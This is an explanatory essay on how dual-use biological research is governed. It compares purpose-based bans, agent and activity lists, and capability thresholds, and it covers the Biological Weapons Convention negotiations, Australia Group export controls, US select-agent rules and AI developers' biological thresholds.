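# Shared lists of dangerous biological activities and the biological thresholds of AI developers

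## Dual use, lists and thresholds

Much of the knowledge, material and equipment that biologists use to understand disease could also help someone cause it. Writers on science policy call this potential for both beneficial and harmful use "dual use". Governments want to keep biology out of weapons while leaving medicine and agriculture free to use it, so they need a way to decide which work to control. Diplomats set one boundary in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty under which states give up biological weapons. Export officials, laboratory inspectors and research funders have set others, but states have never agreed on a single worldwide list of dangerous agents or experiments.

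Since 2023 some AI developers have set their own thresholds. Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and can answer questions and carry out tasks in biology as well as in fields such as law and programming. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which model abilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. These include the ability to help with biological weapons.

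### What "dual use" means

European export rules, quoted by Harris, Acton and Lin in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, define dual-use goods as items "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", and the US Code of Federal Regulations has similar wording. This definition rests on the characteristics of the item, so an official can largely apply it without knowing much about the buyer.

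The distinction between civilian and military uses fits biology badly. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, point out that military uses and harmful uses only partly overlap. An army laboratory that develops protection against an enemy's weapon has a military purpose that many people would call good. A drug company that made people ill to sell them the cure would be a civilian business doing harm. They therefore divide military purposes into offensive and protective, and concede that some protective research would probably help an attacker too.

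Most writers on the life sciences have accordingly come to define dual use by beneficial and harmful use. Concern has also shifted from goods that cross a border to research itself, a change that *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* traces to an influential 2004 report by the US National Research Council. But people disagree about what counts as harm, so two conscientious officials could classify the same project differently without either being wrong about the biology. Researchers at the University of Maryland, whose proposal Harris and her co-authors describe, included accidents as well as deliberate misuse. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, counts every new weapon as a bad use, even one that a friendly state builds for its defence, though he admits that he does not argue for this. Miller and Selgelid allow for protective military work in a just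 war. Views also differ between regions. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports interviews and laboratory observation in sub-Saharan Africa, where scientists regarded dual-use risks as hypothetical and worried more about poor waste disposal in their own laboratories.

Almost anything could conceivably be misused, so even people who agree on what counts as harm still need to decide which research counts as dual use. In *What is "Dual Use" Research?*, a reply to Miller and Selgelid, Resnik (2008) argued that a narrow definition misses dangerous work, while a wide one burdens harmless science with paperwork. As an example of what a narrow definition would miss, he gave a mathematical model that involved no experiments with dangerous microbes but that US health officials asked a journal not to publish. The editors published it because they judged that it would help public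 health agencies more than it would help an attacker.

Forge defines an item as dual use if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. His example is scissors, which are dual use from the airport security gate until the passenger leaves baggage claim. This definition keeps the category manageable, but its contents change with place and time, and somebody has to keep estimating risks and threats. Forge also excludes the most dangerous pathogens because he says they have no good use and simply need guarding. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary practice, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests have legitimate reasons to hold such samples. The more useful convention is to count pathogens as dual-use materials,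 along with the knowledge and tools for studying them.

Dual-use research of concern is the policy term for life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious, wide harm. The US government's 2012 definition, which *Gaps in the International Governance of Dual-Use Research of Concern* (Millett, 2017) adopts, covers research that officials or scientists can "reasonably" anticipate will yield such results. Resnik had already asked, about an earlier version of that wording, whether a five per cent chance of misuse is enough or ten, and whether the threat must be to one life or to a hundred. The definition contains no figure for either.

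### The dual-use dilemma

Dual use is a property of things, whereas a dual-use dilemma is a situation in which a person has to choose. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) gives the dilemma three conditions: someone is considering a project likely to create or spread scientific knowledge; people could use that knowledge in morally desirable and undesirable ways; and the risk of undesirable use is high enough that it is unclear whether the person may go ahead. Much dual-use work does not meet the third condition and so poses no dilemma.

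The choice is hard because the people making it do not know how others will use the research. Miller and Selgelid distinguish the original users of research, who do the work or apply it as intended, from secondary users, who use it for some other purpose. A researcher may know her own motives but nothing about a stranger who reads her paper five years later. Governments face the same uncertainty, and they are responsible for their citizens' health as well as their security. *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009), a briefing for the UK Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, says it is unclear how to prevent misuse without giving up the benefits. Formal review does not remove the uncertainty. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reviewers have to estimate whether unspecified users will use a set of findings to develop an open-ended range of destructive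 capabilities over an unspecified period.

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on chemical and biological weapons, tried to make such judgements more systematic. *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, a collection he edited, which MIT Press published in 2012 after his death, rates emerging technologies as high, medium or low on four aspects of risk: how accessible the technology is, how easily someone could misuse it, how much harm could follow and how soon. The ratings leave out intent because Tucker thought the evidence could not support guesses about human motives, especially those of terrorist groups. His framework therefore presumes that some people with access to a technology will mean harm.

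Michael Moodie, who reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, objected to this presumption. One of the book's own case studies describes how a British insecticide became a chemical weapon only because people in government and industry worked to convert it. If misuse takes that kind of effort, Moodie argued, the assessment should include intent, however hard it is to judge. He has a good case when the possible user is a state, because intelligence services can study its programmes and statements over years. But Tucker's presumption is difficult to avoid in a rule that must cover people nobody has identified.

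### Drawing a line by purpose, by list or by capability

An official deciding about a particular laboratory needs a rule she can apply with the information she has. For example, a public-health laboratory that studies how a respiratory virus spreads produces results that are indispensable for stopping outbreaks but that people could also misuse. *Benefits of a European Project on Diagnostics of Highly Pathogenic Agents* makes the same point about research on pathogens generally. Officials could regulate this laboratory in three different ways.

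The Biological Weapons Convention can ban any biological agent, depending on why someone holds it. Lawyers call this rule a general-purpose criterion. States may not develop or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. To apply the rule to a laboratory that holds a virus, an official must know why the laboratory has it and whether the kind and amount of material fit that reason. She would look at who funds the work, what the staff do and where the results go. A laboratory that tracks outbreaks for a health ministry would pass easily.

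The rule's great strength is that it cannot go out of date. Harris explains in *Dual-Use Threats* that its wording covers every later development in the life sciences, including organisms that did not exist when diplomats drafted it. Its weakness is that purpose is hard to prove. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* observes that permitted and prohibited work are hard to tell apart in basic biology because the techniques are the same. Even with better evidence, the rule would leave a gap, because it tests the purpose of the present holder, while the dual-use dilemma comes largely from what someone else might do later.

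An agent list names the pathogens and toxins to which a rule applies. An official needs to know only which agent a laboratory is handling, and can often read that off a shipping document. The rule applies if the agent is listed, however benign or alarming the work may be. This simplicity is very useful to a customs service, but a list that covers only named agents becomes outdated as new ones are made. Harris writes that states took fewer than two dozen biological agents into their weapons programmes during the Cold War, whereas newer techniques allow scientists to make an almost unlimited number of modified organisms, most of which no list will name.

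An activity list names kinds of experiment, or experimental outcomes, instead of organisms. To apply it, the official must know what the scientists plan to do and what they can reasonably expect to happen. A list of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous would cover work that the laboratory expects to make the virus more transmissible, but not the reconstruction of past outbreaks from patient records. Work to make a virus more transmissible is one kind of gain-of-function research, a broad term for research that gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Only some of this research is dangerous. An activity list can catch risky work on an organism that nobody thought to name, but it depends on a forecast of the experiment's results rather than the identity of the virus, and the person best placed to make that forecast is usually the scientist who wants to do the experiment.

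**By threshold of capability.** The remaining method judges a tool or body of knowledge by what it enables people to do, rather than by motive or name. To measure this, an official needs a task, a baseline and a level at which the difference from the baseline matters. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much more likely someone is to succeed at the task with the tool than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. For the virus laboratory, the official would have to find out how much closer its methods, data or software bring an outsider to causing harm than public material already does.

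Regulators do not usually measure laboratories like this, and it is not obvious how they could. Tucker's ratings of accessibility and ease of misuse come close, but Moodie doubted that another equally expert group would have reached the same ratings. An AI model is easier to test, since an evaluator can give it the same tasks many times and compare people who have the model with people who do not. If the laboratory uses such a model to analyse its data, it may face restrictions however responsibly it behaves, because a capability threshold applies to the model and the safeguards depend on what the model could do for any user.

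| Line drawn by | What the official must find out | The virus laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the holder has the material, and whether type and quantity fit | Passes if the work serves public health |
| Agent list | Which organism it is | Covered if the virus is on the list |
| Activity list | What the scientists plan and can expect to result | Covered if they expect a listed outcome |
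| Capability threshold | How much the tool or knowledge adds to what people can already do | Depends on measured uplift, whoever the user is |

In practice, governments mix these methods. The Australia Group, an informal body of states that coordinate their export controls, keeps lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment. Its members have also agreed to control unlisted items when they have information that a buyer may want the items for biological weapons. These "catch-all" controls, as Harris calls them, add a purpose rule to the lists.

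### Four uses of a list

Suppose now that the laboratory's virus does appear on a list. What happens next depends entirely on what officials use the list for.

- To ban: the laboratory must give up its samples, and the research ends.
- To license: the laboratory may hold the virus once an authority has approved it, or a foreign supplier must obtain a permit before shipping. The Australia Group's lists serve export licensing.
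- To trigger review: a committee reads the research plan, weighs its risks against its benefits, and may let the work proceed unchanged.
- To require declaration: the laboratory or its government reports the work to an authority or to other states, and the research carries on.

Needlessly including an agent does more harm on a list of prohibitions, where it stops useful science, than on a list for declaration, where it adds a few hours of paperwork. A list for review or declaration can therefore be long and somewhat speculative, but a list of prohibitions needs to be short and well founded. In 2014, the states that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention recognised part of this in a common understanding, quoted by Millett, that identifying research as being of dual-use concern calls for greater national oversight but is not by itself sufficient reason to forbid the work or restrict access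 to it.

People who argue about lists often don't say what the list would be used for. A virologist who opposes a list because it would halt vaccine research is assuming that listing means a ban, or a licence so slow that it amounts to one. An official may want only to know which laboratories work with which organisms. The two can argue at length about whether a virus is dangerous enough to include, even though they agree about the virus and disagree only about what inclusion would do. Some disagreements remain after this is clarified, because declarations can expose commercial secrets or defensive research, and reviews take up scientists' time. But these are objections to a particular procedure, and a government can address them by changing the procedure without changing the list.

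### Why AI developers face the same question

Tucker argued that risk assessment in this field had been too "artifact-centric", concentrating on materials and equipment when know-how and intangible information were becoming more important. Moodie concluded that governments therefore cannot remove the danger by locking up materials and equipment, and must manage it instead. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, address the same problem of governing dual use in information technology. Frontier AI models belong to both fields because they are software that can supply biological know-how on request.

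The developer of an AI model, like a researcher publishing a paper, does not know who its readers will be, and it has many more of them. A student revising for an examination, a vaccine designer and someone planning an attack may all put similar questions to the model, and the developer has to settle on safeguards before most of them use it. It can draw lines in the same ways that biologists and diplomats have, with the same drawbacks. It can forbid harmful purposes in its terms of use, but users can misstate their purpose and the developer has little means of checking. A list of forbidden topics is easier to enforce, but it turns away legitimate biologists and misses dangerous requests that mention nothing on the list.

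Frontier safety frameworks rely mainly on the remaining method, the capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. The developer can then decide how strongly to protect the model without judging each user's intentions or relying on a complete catalogue of dangerous organisms. But it must define how much help is too much, for whom and compared with what, and then find a test that shows whether a model gives that much help.

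## The ban by purpose and the failed attempt to add lists

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) contains the general-purpose criterion and names no organism. It bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes, along with weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Between 1995 and 2001, its member states tried and failed to add lists of agents and equipment to give governments and inspectors something more definite to work with than a holder's purpose.

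### How the general-purpose criterion works

Type and quantity are separate tests, and a holder must pass both. A public-health laboratory that keeps a few vials of a dangerous virus to check its diagnostic kits has a peaceful reason for both the type and the amount. If its stock grew a thousandfold, the type would still be justified, but the director would need to explain the amount, perhaps by producing a contract to supply a vaccine trial. A strain with no conceivable use in medicine, protection or agriculture fails on type, even in tiny amounts. No fixed figure separates a legal quantity from an illegal one, so a vaccine manufacturer may lawfully hold far more of an agent than a small military laboratory could explain.

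Article I covers development but does not mention research, and states have never agreed where research ends and development begins. It does not mention use either, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited using biological weapons in war. At their 1996 review conference, the member states declared that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes would effectively violate Article I as well.

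The phrase about types and quantities goes back to a draft treaty that Britain presented in 1969. A ban on named organisms would have had to exempt vaccine makers, hospitals and veterinary services, which work with the same organisms as a weapons programme, and those exemptions would have depended on purpose anyway. A government could also have taken a list as permission to work on anything not on it. The drafters instead covered agents and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so the rule does not go out of date as new ones appear. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, the chair opened the session by pointing to recent accounts of researchers using artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I applied to those viruses as soon as they existed, while a list would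 have had to be amended to include them.

Because the ban is so broad, nobody can verify compliance without judging intent, and the BWC provides no inspectors to gather evidence of intent. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. After an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an illegal weapons programme.

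Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, accepts the common view that the BWC is weak because it lacks institutions and formal verification, but he gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. This claim is hard to prove, since governments may have had other reasons to avoid them, but it explains why many diplomats have been wary of any addition that might narrow Article I.

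### How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines purpose and lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, also bans by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities consistent with that purpose. But this treaty has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, and inspectors need to know which sites to visit, so the drafters attached three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and Schedule 2 contains those that fall between the two.

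The schedules mainly determine what governments declare and what inspectors routinely visit. A government must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and routine inspection begins at 200 tonnes. Under the stricter rules for Schedule 1, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, so the Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was a chemical weapon even though no schedule listed it. Member states added agents of this kind to Schedule 1 the following year, and from then on governments had to declare them.

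A biological agreement on the same model would have left Article I unchanged and used lists of pathogens to decide which laboratories a government had to declare. The negotiators knew about this model, since the draft preamble in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group* (1997) welcomed the chemical treaty's entry into force that April, along with its measures for verifying compliance.

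The model is harder to apply to biology, however. Chemical plants that matter to the treaty tend to be large, and a stock of a chemical grows only when somebody makes more. Micro-organisms reproduce, so the amount a laboratory holds on the day of an inspection is a poor guide to what it could have a few days later.

### From the verification experts to the Ad Hoc Group

Member states first asked whether anyone could check compliance. A group of government experts, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures on scientific and technical grounds, ranging from reading a country's scientific publications to taking samples on site. The experts concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some measures in combination could help. In September 1994, a special conference of the member states responded by creating the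 Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement, which became known as the protocol. The Group began work in January 1995. Its mandate included considering definitions and "objective criteria", with lists of agents and threshold quantities given as examples.

Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador who had also chaired the last part of the experts' work, chaired the Group. He gave each subject to a "Friend of the Chair", a delegate who gathered views and drafted text. Ali Mohammadi of Iran handled definitions and criteria, which took up six of the 20 formal meetings in July 1996. In the autumn of 1997, definitions and criteria took up three of the 29 meetings, while measures to promote compliance took up 12.

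The working papers listed in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group* (1996) show that proposals for lists and criteria came from several regions and from both sides of the former Cold War divide. Russia submitted a paper on terms and definitions, and two more on criteria for listing agents that affect animals and plants. South Africa proposed criteria for plant pathogens. New Zealand proposed criteria and lists for animal and plant pathogens, to help verify compliance. Brazil and the United Kingdom jointly proposed a list of equipment that a declared facility would report, and Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, submitted papers on definitions and on what should trigger a declaration.

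### What the draft lists contained

In July 1996 the delegates had three lists, one each for agents that affect people, animals and plants. The human list included toxins as well as organisms. By October 1997 the Group had moved its material into a "rolling text", a complete draft of the protocol with square brackets around any words that at least one delegation had not accepted. The number of entries in the two reports shows how far each list had progressed.

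| List | Entries, July 1996 | Entries, October 1997 | In brackets, October 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens and toxins | 42 | 42 | 9 |
| Animal pathogens | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Plant pathogens | 18 | 21 | 12 |

Delegates were therefore close to agreement on most of the human list but far from it on the animal and plant lists. Names also caused problems. The 1996 animal list contained one pig disease twice, under its two common names, and delegates merged the entries the next year. A footnote to the 1997 plant list warned that scientists were still reclassifying one of the potato pathogens on it. If taxonomists rename an organism, a customs officer or laboratory manager who works from a printed list may no longer recognise it, though it is just as dangerous.

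In 1996 the BWC Ad Hoc Group discussed ten criteria for choosing agents that affect humans. One was whether anyone had developed, produced, stockpiled or used the agent as a weapon. Most of the others concerned the harm it could do, including how ill it made people, how many of them died, how readily it spread and whether effective prevention or treatment was widely available. The rest were practical, such as how hard the agent was to detect. For agents that affect animals and plants, the delegates replaced many of these criteria with severe social and economic damage, and for plants they had staple crops in mind.

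These criteria gave experts a common vocabulary for arguing about whether to list an agent. The delegates meant people to apply them in combination but did not weight them or specify how many an agent had to meet, so there was no procedure for settling disagreements. For example, if an agent had once been part of a weapons programme but a good vaccine now existed, it could be on or off the list depending on which criterion a delegate thought more important.

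Some delegations tried to keep the lists from going out of date by adding whole categories. The 1997 draft has bracketed headings for new organisms resulting from genetic manipulation and for "molecular agents", a term that covered toxins and other substances of biological origin. A proposed definition would have included modified organisms that contained certain genetic material from listed agents, or whose new characteristics placed them in the World Health Organization's two highest risk groups. Such an entry can cover an organism that has no name yet. But a government would have to assess the organism's properties before it knew whether the entry applied, which makes the entry less simple to use than an ordinary agent list.

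### What the lists were for

The delegates mostly intended the lists for use in declarations. Their 1996 paper on compliance recorded general agreement that mandatory declarations could usefully complement the voluntary reports that states already exchanged under the BWC. Work with listed agents would be one trigger for a declaration, and others under discussion were national biological defence programmes, laboratories with the highest level of containment, and vaccine production.

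The delegates struggled to make any of these triggers cover the right facilities. Governments might not have to declare culture collections, which store microbes for other scientists, unless work with listed agents was a trigger by itself. But that trigger might cover every such collection, which the delegates thought could be unworkable. Nobody had settled what "work with" meant, or whether it included diagnosing patients. A trigger for large production plants that did not handle listed agents would have covered food processors and makers of detergent additives. The 1997 draft still gave the minimum production capacity for such plants as either 100 or 1,000 litres.

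The delegates also considered requiring governments to declare genetic modification intended to make an agent more harmful, a trigger that resembles an activity list. They recognised the potential for misuse, but genetic modification was already routine in biotechnology, and they found the dangerous part hard to define. One suggestion was to drop it as a separate trigger and ask about it at facilities that governments declared for other reasons.

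Even the link between lists and declarations was unsettled. In October 1997 the BWC Ad Hoc Group described its list of human pathogens as relevant to "specific measures" to strengthen the treaty, but the words that explained these measures as triggers for declarations were in brackets, which marked text not yet agreed. Another part of the draft would have required governments to report every transfer of a listed agent each year. In the body of the protocol, the sections on lists and on equipment contained only bracketed headings, and the detailed lists were in an annex. A footnote records two views among delegations, one that the lists had received only a preliminary review in their new place, and the other that the Group had sufficiently discussed how to incorporate them.

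### The objections to definitions and quantity limits

The grounds for the objections are easier to establish than who raised them, because the reports do not name the states on either side of these disputes. They follow UN practice by introducing each objection with a phrase such as "a view was expressed". Russia's 1996 papers suggest that it favoured precise terms and criteria.

One dispute was over whether to define terms in Article I, such as "biological agents" or "hostile purposes". Some delegations argued that this would in effect amend the BWC without following the amendment procedure in Article XI. Others replied that nobody could verify compliance with undefined terms, and that defining them would not change the treaty. The drafts partly support the objectors. One bracketed definition in 1997 covered micro-organisms "designed" to cause harm, which, read literally, excludes every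 pathogen that evolved naturally. A definition of "hostile purposes" covered only use by states, not by terrorists. Better drafting could have fixed both faults, but they show how an attempt to clarify a broad prohibition can narrow it.

Quantity limits caused a sharper dispute. A 1996 proposal would have set a limit of five kilograms of any one type of agent or toxin for work that tests protection against biological weapons. Critics thought that different agents needed different limits, that a limit could not serve as a trigger for declarations, or that limits were useless because a laboratory could rapidly increase its stock. The 1997 draft would have set the limit for each agent according to the dose needed to cause an effect and the concentration of the preparation, so a laboratory would have been allowed to store less of a more potent material. The limits applied only to stocks that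 governments kept for defensive work, not to day-to-day work or the production of medicines.

A rival one-sentence paragraph directly below this proposal states that thresholds are meant to limit the scope of Article I and have no value for the protocol. According to a long footnote, supporters of this paragraph held that no one can define a peaceful quantity apart from the circumstances of its use, and that even a small amount may violate the treaty if the purpose is hostile. They argued that a state might hide offensive work behind an allowance for defence. They also thought the figures would give a misleading picture of a facility's activity, because stocks within the limit in the morning could exceed it within hours. They added that quantity limits lay outside the Group's mandate.

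The objectors' argument about the mandate was weak because, as supporters of thresholds pointed out, the mandate mentions threshold quantities by name. The supporters considered thresholds essential to effective verification and denied that they would affect Article I. In principle they had a case, since the one-tonne ceiling in the Chemical Weapons Convention does not entitle anybody to a tonne of nerve agent for use in war. The ban by purpose also applies below the ceiling. But the 1997 proposal was worded as a permission, under which each state "can store" the established quantities for defensive purposes. The objectors were right to worry that a government caught with a suspicious stock could cite that sentence. Their point about reproduction would have held however well the sentence was drafted.

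None of these arguments counts against a list that triggers declarations, because such a list does not permit anyone to hold anything, and Article I still covers agents that are not on it. The reports contain no comparable case against agent lists as such, only disagreements about particular entries, criteria and uses.

The proposals in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group* (1999) had changed little since 1997. The headings for lists, equipment and thresholds were still in brackets, and the footnote on whether definitions would amend the treaty had the same wording. But some new drafting made the purpose of the lists clearer by describing the annex as a list of the agents and toxins relevant to declarations.

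### The composite text and the end of the negotiation

By early 2001 the rolling text still contained many brackets, and Tóth concluded that delegations would not remove them by going through it line by line. On 30 March he circulated a "composite text", a complete draft that replaced the disputed passages with his own compromises. It kept an agent list and used it as most of the earlier discussion had suggested. Governments would have had to declare facilities that did certain kinds of work with the agents and toxins named in an annex. They would also have had to declare defence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some production plants. Article I was unchanged, so a state could still break the treaty with an agent that was not on the list. In this respect the composite text resembled the Chemical Weapons Convention.

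On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the head of the US delegation, told the Group that the United States could not support the text, and that no amendment would change this. His government judged that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He objected to the whole approach, so rewriting the agent list would not have met his objection. The other delegations did not continue without the United States, and the session ended in August without an agreed report on its proceedings. Diplomats and scholars still disagree about whether the US decision caused the failure or spared other governments from opposing the text themselves.

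In December of that year, on the last day of the treaty's review conference, the United States proposed ending the Group's mandate. The conference broke up and did not reconvene until November 2002. For the next two decades, member states met every year to exchange information and discuss science but did not negotiate on verification.

### The Working Group since 2022

The question came up again at the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, when the treaty had 184 member states. CBW Events reported that some delegations wanted negotiations on new multilateral verification arrangements and others resisted them. The United States had by then proposed a working group, and the conference set one up. Its mandate covers seven subjects: international cooperation, scientific and technological developments, transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance to states that suffer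 an attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances. The conference also asked the group to recommend how to establish two permanent bodies, one to review science and technology and one to promote cooperation. An agent list is not among the seven subjects, although a discussion of verification could lead to one.

The Working Group decides by consensus, so a single state can block it. Its fifth session, in December 2024, broke down without agreement on the two bodies. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024), held directly afterwards, scheduled two more sessions for August and December 2025. The review conference had encouraged the Group to finish by the end of 2025. At the August session the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, introduced his own rolling text. According to CBW Events, it left out the two bodies because Meyer was discussing them separately. For the December session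 he submitted the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), but the Group did not adopt it. Members added a session in February 2026 and shortened the one planned for August to a week.

The current draft includes a scientific advisory body, and delegates have settled much of its design. Its experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. A Review Group would report to the member states every year and compile its findings for the review conference every five years. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects for a fixed time. In August 2026 delegates agreed on this reporting schedule and on most of the topics and procedures. They were still arguing about how to balance the experts by region and gender, and the United States was the only delegation that did not join a consensus on this issue. *Biological Risks Are Growing.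 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, also singled out this part of the talks for measurable progress.

The negotiators of the 1990s had no standing body of this kind within the BWC. If states ever adopted a list, they would need someone to tell them when a name had changed or a new agent should be added, and the Review Group could do that if asked. So far, delegates have discussed the group as a source of advice. The disputes that CBW Events described in August concerned sanctions and export restrictions, money for the cooperation fund, the role of consensus and the form of any verification arrangement. None was about a list of agents or a threshold quantity.

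On verification, the draft proposes only another open-ended working group, which would discuss the subject after the present one has finished. The United States has raised questions about references to "legally binding" measures, and India wants any arrangement to treat all member states equally. Delegates agreed on most of the topics for the proposed group only after a Dutch facilitator offered wording taken from the prohibitions in Article I. As in the 1990s, delegates found the treaty's original wording easier to accept than a new description of what it covers.

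When the August session closed, the treaty's secretariat calculated that delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft, either formally or in informal consultations. But every agreed paragraph is provisional until the whole report is adopted, and the remaining text includes the hardest subject, the restrictions that exporting countries place on biological materials and technology. NTI described the positions on these restrictions as deeply contested. According to CBW Events, most delegations broadly support the direction of the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

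The Working Group holds its tenth and last session from 7 to 11 December 2026 and reports to the review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he expected agreement, but that without it the whole process risked "imploding". Some delegates already wonder privately whether another forum would serve them better. Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice, and that states could organise scientific advice and investigations of alleged attacks under it. The Protocol does not promise technological cooperation, so its members would not have to balance one body against another. But it prohibits only the use of biological weapons, and decisions about which agents a laboratory may hold would still fall under the BWC.

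## Lists of agents in export control, laboratory security and DNA screening

While delegates in Geneva argued over a global list, smaller groups of governments and companies put agent lists into routine use. Exporters check one list to see whether they need to apply for a licence before shipping a sample abroad. American laboratories check another to see whether they need to register with the government before keeping a dangerous virus. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with genetic sequences taken from such lists and look more closely at any that match.

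Nearly every government can agree on a list with a narrow enough purpose. *Synopsis of Biological Safety and Security Arrangements* (Gronvall and Rozo, 2015) describes the International Health Regulations, which bind all 194 members of the World Health Organization. The regulations require governments to report even a single case of any disease on a short list that includes smallpox and polio. For other outbreaks, officials assess whether the disease threatens other countries.

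### Export licences and the Australia Group

The Australia Group began in 1985, after a United Nations investigation into chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war found that some ingredients and equipment had come from Western suppliers. Its members added biological weapons to the Group's scope in 1991. The Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, with Australia as permanent chair. To join, a country must belong to both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties, produce or ship controlled goods, and run an effective licensing system, and every existing member must agree. India was the most recent country to join, in 2018.

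Two of the Australia Group's five lists cover pathogens and toxins, and a third covers biological equipment. The Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has entries for 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and two fungi. Members last changed it in March 2026, when they removed one virus.

Technical experts from the Australia Group's member states discuss new developments. Licensing officials then consider proposals to change a list and decide by consensus, usually without needing approval from the annual plenary. Between meetings, a change can pass if nobody objects by a deadline. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), the Group has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the other export control regimes, which, unlike the Group, all include Russia.

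The Australia Group publishes four factors that members consider when deciding whether to control an item: whether anyone has used or sought it for weapons, whether it has significant potential for such use, whether controlling it would hinder weapons programmes, and whether officials could enforce the control at reasonable cost. A dangerous organism may therefore be a poor candidate for control. The bacterium that causes tetanus, for example, is only on a separate warning list. Members note that it is found everywhere, but that past weapons programmes acquired it.

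The Group's decisions have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law, which can take a long time. In June 2023 members agreed to list neosaxitoxin, a shellfish toxin closely related to one already listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, made the change in *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, 18 months after members agreed to it. The same rule added a control on machines that make protein fragments, which members had agreed to only six months before. The Group's 2024 decisions became binding law in every EU country in November 2025 through the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025).

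National lists also differ in content. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the EU update included items that EU governments had agreed on unanimously but the export control regimes had not. The United States also controls some pathogens on its own.

The public-health laboratory must apply for a licence to send its virus to a colleague abroad if the virus is listed. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials then consider whether the stated use makes sense, what they know about the recipient and whether someone might divert the shipment. They must refuse if they judge that the virus is meant for a weapon or that the risk of diversion is significant. Most applications succeed. The exporting government alone decides, and members may speed up licensing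 for destinations they trust. In December 2023, for instance, the United States eased its licence requirements for sending listed pathogens to allied countries (Federal Register, 2023).

Listing also helps members coordinate. If one government refuses a licence, another that receives an essentially identical application must consult it before approving the sale. This "no undercut" policy does not apply to refusals under the catch-all controls on unlisted goods. So a government can stop a suspicious export of an unlisted organism, but the buyer may find a supplier in another member state, which has no duty to consult the first.

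The lists have other gaps. They apply to exports, so licensing officials don't normally learn of transfers within one country. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers automated machines that make DNA above a certain length, along with technical know-how, but exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. These exemptions are reasonable, since a government could hardly license every published paper. But Brockmann notes that concern has shifted from goods to the transfer of know-how through scientific cooperation, and he wants the Group to explain more openly what lists cannot do. At the June 2026 plenary, members discussed artificial intelligence and noted both benefits and risks.

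Countries outside the Australia Group nevertheless use its lists. Albania and Montenegro formally adopted the Group's rules in 2025, the first to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. According to the Australia Group (2026), many other non-members use the lists in their national systems, although some importing countries object that the controls discriminate against them.

### Laboratory registration and the select agent list

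The United States uses a different list to decide which laboratories and people may handle dangerous agents at home. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) traces these rules to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Congress first barred certain people from possessing the listed pathogens and toxins, which the law calls "select agents". In 2002 it added registration and background checks.

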